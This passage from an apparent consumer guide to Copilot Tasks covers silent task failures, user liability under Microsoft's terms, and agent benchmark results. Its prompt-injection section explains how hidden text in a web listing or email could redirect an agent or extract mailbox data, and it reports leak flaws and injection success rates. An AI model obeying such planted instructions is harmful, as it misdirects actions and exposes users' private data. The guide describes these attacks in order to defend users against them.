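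The task list may not show that a task is failing. *All scheduled prompts failing* (sbhatti, May 2026) describes this happening in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the work product. The scheduled prompts appeared in the "Active" list with the correct times, but this meant only that Copilot would try to run them. Every one failed when it ran, even a simple request to list the past five days' emails, although the same prompts worked in ordinary chat.

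Copilot Tasks can also get stuck without reporting a failure. In *How do I get Windows Copilot Tasks feature out of a loop?*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Harbison (2026) described a job that still appeared to be running after nearly a week. It kept cycling through messages such as "Thinking this through" and "Putting together a Plan". Harbison also couldn't start new tasks, and the weekly allowance hadn't reset. In a support chat copied into the post, the agent attributed all the symptoms to a stuck task on Microsoft's side.

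That could also explain why the limits never reset for Ali and Cen, who posted within a week of Harbison, though neither mentioned a job still running. The thread contains no confirmed fix. Quitting Copilot and restarting Windows, the advice in an automatically generated answer, is unlikely to free a task stuck in the cloud. The user can try stopping or deleting the task in the Tasks view. Starting the same job repeatedly may use up the allowance, since Cumbers found that failed attempts counted against it.

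A scheduled task can also keep running properly after it has stopped being useful. An apartment search may continue after the user has moved, or a price alert may use a limit that made sense six months ago, so it is worth including an end date in the request. If the request asks for an email after every run, even one with no results, a missing email is a sign that something has gone wrong. The user still has to notice that it's missing, so a monthly calendar reminder to check the task is also worth setting up.

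### Prompt injection

Unlike these failures, prompt injection is deliberate. Suppose a user asks Copilot to watch used car listings and write to the seller of the best one. One listing contains text, hidden from human visitors, that tells AI systems to contact a different seller. If Copilot reads the hidden text and treats it as an instruction, it will write to the wrong person.

In this example, the user loses little more than the chance to buy the car. The risk grows if the agent can also read the user's email. A hidden instruction could then direct the agent to find private information in the mailbox and pass it on through a message or web form. Anyone who knows the user's email address can also send an email containing hidden instructions.

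Microsoft says users should stop and review a task if Copilot visits unexpected sites, requests unfamiliar approvals or attempts actions they didn't intend. The mistake in the car example would still be easy to miss, because Copilot would stay on the listing site and ask for approval to email a seller, as the user expected. The only clue in the approval request might be the recipient's name, so the user should check it against the advertisement.

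The user can also limit the possible damage by not giving a job access it doesn't need. Copilot can search car listings without reading anyone's email, so the user can unlink the mailbox first and write to the seller themselves. Cowork users can temporarily switch off a connector without unlinking it. Parikh told Barry that people need finer controls than an on/off switch. A setting that let an agent read only one folder of the mailbox would help here.

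Researchers have found related flaws in other Copilot products. In early December 2026, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) described three ways a malicious email could make the work assistant leak private data. The recipient didn't have to open the email, because Copilot could retrieve it while answering an ordinary request. Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. The researchers knew of no real attacks, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign" to steal data.

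Another set of flaws, called CoSnitch, let Copilot leak sensitive data, partly through tampering with its memory. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the security company Varonis discovered the flaws, and Microsoft fixed them on its own servers. Neither report shows that Copilot Tasks had the same flaws. But Tasks can also store memories, so after a suspicious run it makes sense to delete any unfamiliar ones and check the sent mail.

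### What tests of other agents show

Tests of other agents give a rough idea of what current models can do, but they can't provide a failure rate for Tasks because Microsoft hasn't disclosed which model it uses. Tests of finished products have also left Tasks out. *CAP* (2026), for example, tested five commercial browser agents on 198 jobs that involved several websites, but did so in November and December 2025, before Microsoft launched Tasks.

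Browser Use, a company that makes software for browser agents, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 100 jobs on live websites, including searching, filling in forms and working with downloaded files. The model passed 80. Of the 20 failed jobs, four reached the 30-minute time limit and 16 produced results marked as incorrect. If Tasks fails in similar proportions, a user who watches only for stalled jobs will miss most of the failures.

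OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Both companies have since released newer models. These scores aren't comparable with Browser Use's because the tasks differ, and neither test measures how well an agent handles a booking or cancellation in a real person's account.

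Results on prompt injection improved a lot during 2026. In February, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

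If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The success rate was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried.

A public contest tested a wider range of models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026), the security company Gray Swan AI reported that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios involving tools, programming and computer use. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack. Even a 0.5% rate matters on the open web, because if it held for a thousand agents reading the same malicious page, the attack would succeed against about five of them.

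*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found much stronger resistance in June. None of 140 attacks on multi-step web jobs worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, though with that many attempts the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Saban wrote the attacks by hand, and argues that earlier papers reported success rates of 42% to 98% largely because other researchers had refined their attack text by machine. The result is encouraging about familiar tricks, but it is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can also refine the text by machine.

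In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in resisting prompt injection were in coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. Anthropic was testing its own models, though the Gray Swan test came from another company.

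TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that few prompt-injection attacks succeeded directly through the chat, but more succeeded through tools and outside content. The second result is more relevant to Tasks because it reads outside content all the time.

The best current models therefore seem hard to deceive while browsing. If the agent runs on one of them, a user faces less risk from prompt injection in December 2026 than in February. Microsoft says Copilot includes safeguards against these risks, but it hasn't published how well they work in Tasks.

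### Who answers for mistakes

Microsoft writes on its support page, "You are responsible for what Copilot Tasks does on your behalf", and it forbids people to use Tasks to avoid responsibility for their actions or decisions.

The Copilot Terms of Use go further, making users "solely responsible" for any Actions they request and for "any results or consequences" (Microsoft, 2025). This version took effect in October 2025 and was still online the following April. The terms predate Tasks, but they define Actions as automated tasks that Copilot carries out at the user's request, a definition that easily covers Tasks.

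Microsoft also gives no warranty, and users agree to cover its losses if their use of Copilot leads to a claim against the company. Disputes over a purchase made through Copilot's shopping features are with the seller, and disputes over the payment are with the bank or card company. A user who finds a wrong order should therefore contact the seller first, and quickly, while it may still be possible to cancel.

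In the same terms, Microsoft describes Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and tells people not to rely on it for important advice. That is a strange description of an assistant that the company promotes for booking plumbers and tailoring résumés. After people noticed the wording in spring 2026, Microsoft told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot was meant for all uses, and ITPro reported that the company planned to change the wording. ITPro also found that the terms of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic include warnings about errors, but those companies didn't call their products entertainment.

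A user who loses money may recover very little from Microsoft. The wider Microsoft Services Agreement, which also covers consumer Copilot, limits damages to one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free (version effective 30 September 2026, archived by the site ConductAtlas). If Copilot wrongly made the $420 hotel booking, a Premium subscriber paying $19.99 a month could presumably claim about $20. The agreement rules out class actions, and Microsoft (2026) says that new arbitration cases will go to JAMS, a private provider. Consumer law may give people stronger rights in some places.

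Microsoft doesn't set out a full argument for this arrangement, but its documents contain the main reasons. AI models are "probabilistic", according to Microsoft's August note, so the company's safeguards will sometimes fail. Copilot also uses web pages that Microsoft doesn't control. The user chooses the job, can watch and stop it, and approves the important actions. Microsoft can't know whether a traveller wanted a cheaper hotel, and guaranteeing every errand would expose it to enormous risk.

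The objection is that users can't supervise work that Microsoft designed to run without them. In its launch post, Microsoft promised that Tasks would work "in the background" and report back when done, but also wrote that it was "not autopilot". On the support page, Microsoft tells users to "monitor the task closely", but also says that approvals given at setup can let later runs proceed unattended. Users can't closely monitor a job that runs while they are asleep. Watching a 40-minute job during the day takes 40 minutes, and many people could have done the errand themselves in that time.

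Approvals only partly answer the objection, because people often approve requests they should reject. The Services Agreement, according to the copy at ConductAtlas, also bars users from letting AI take actions with a consequential effect on anyone's financial position "without appropriate human oversight". An approval given at setup might count as oversight for a small purchase, but it probably wouldn't for a large one whose price and terms nobody had seen.

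The terms treat users the same whether or not Copilot followed their instructions, but the case for making users responsible is much stronger when the mistake follows from what they asked for. Someone who writes "rebook when the price drops" and loses money on fees could have written a better rule. If they wrote "only if I save at least $60 after all fees" and Copilot didn't follow it, they had already set a clear limit and weren't there to stop the mistake.
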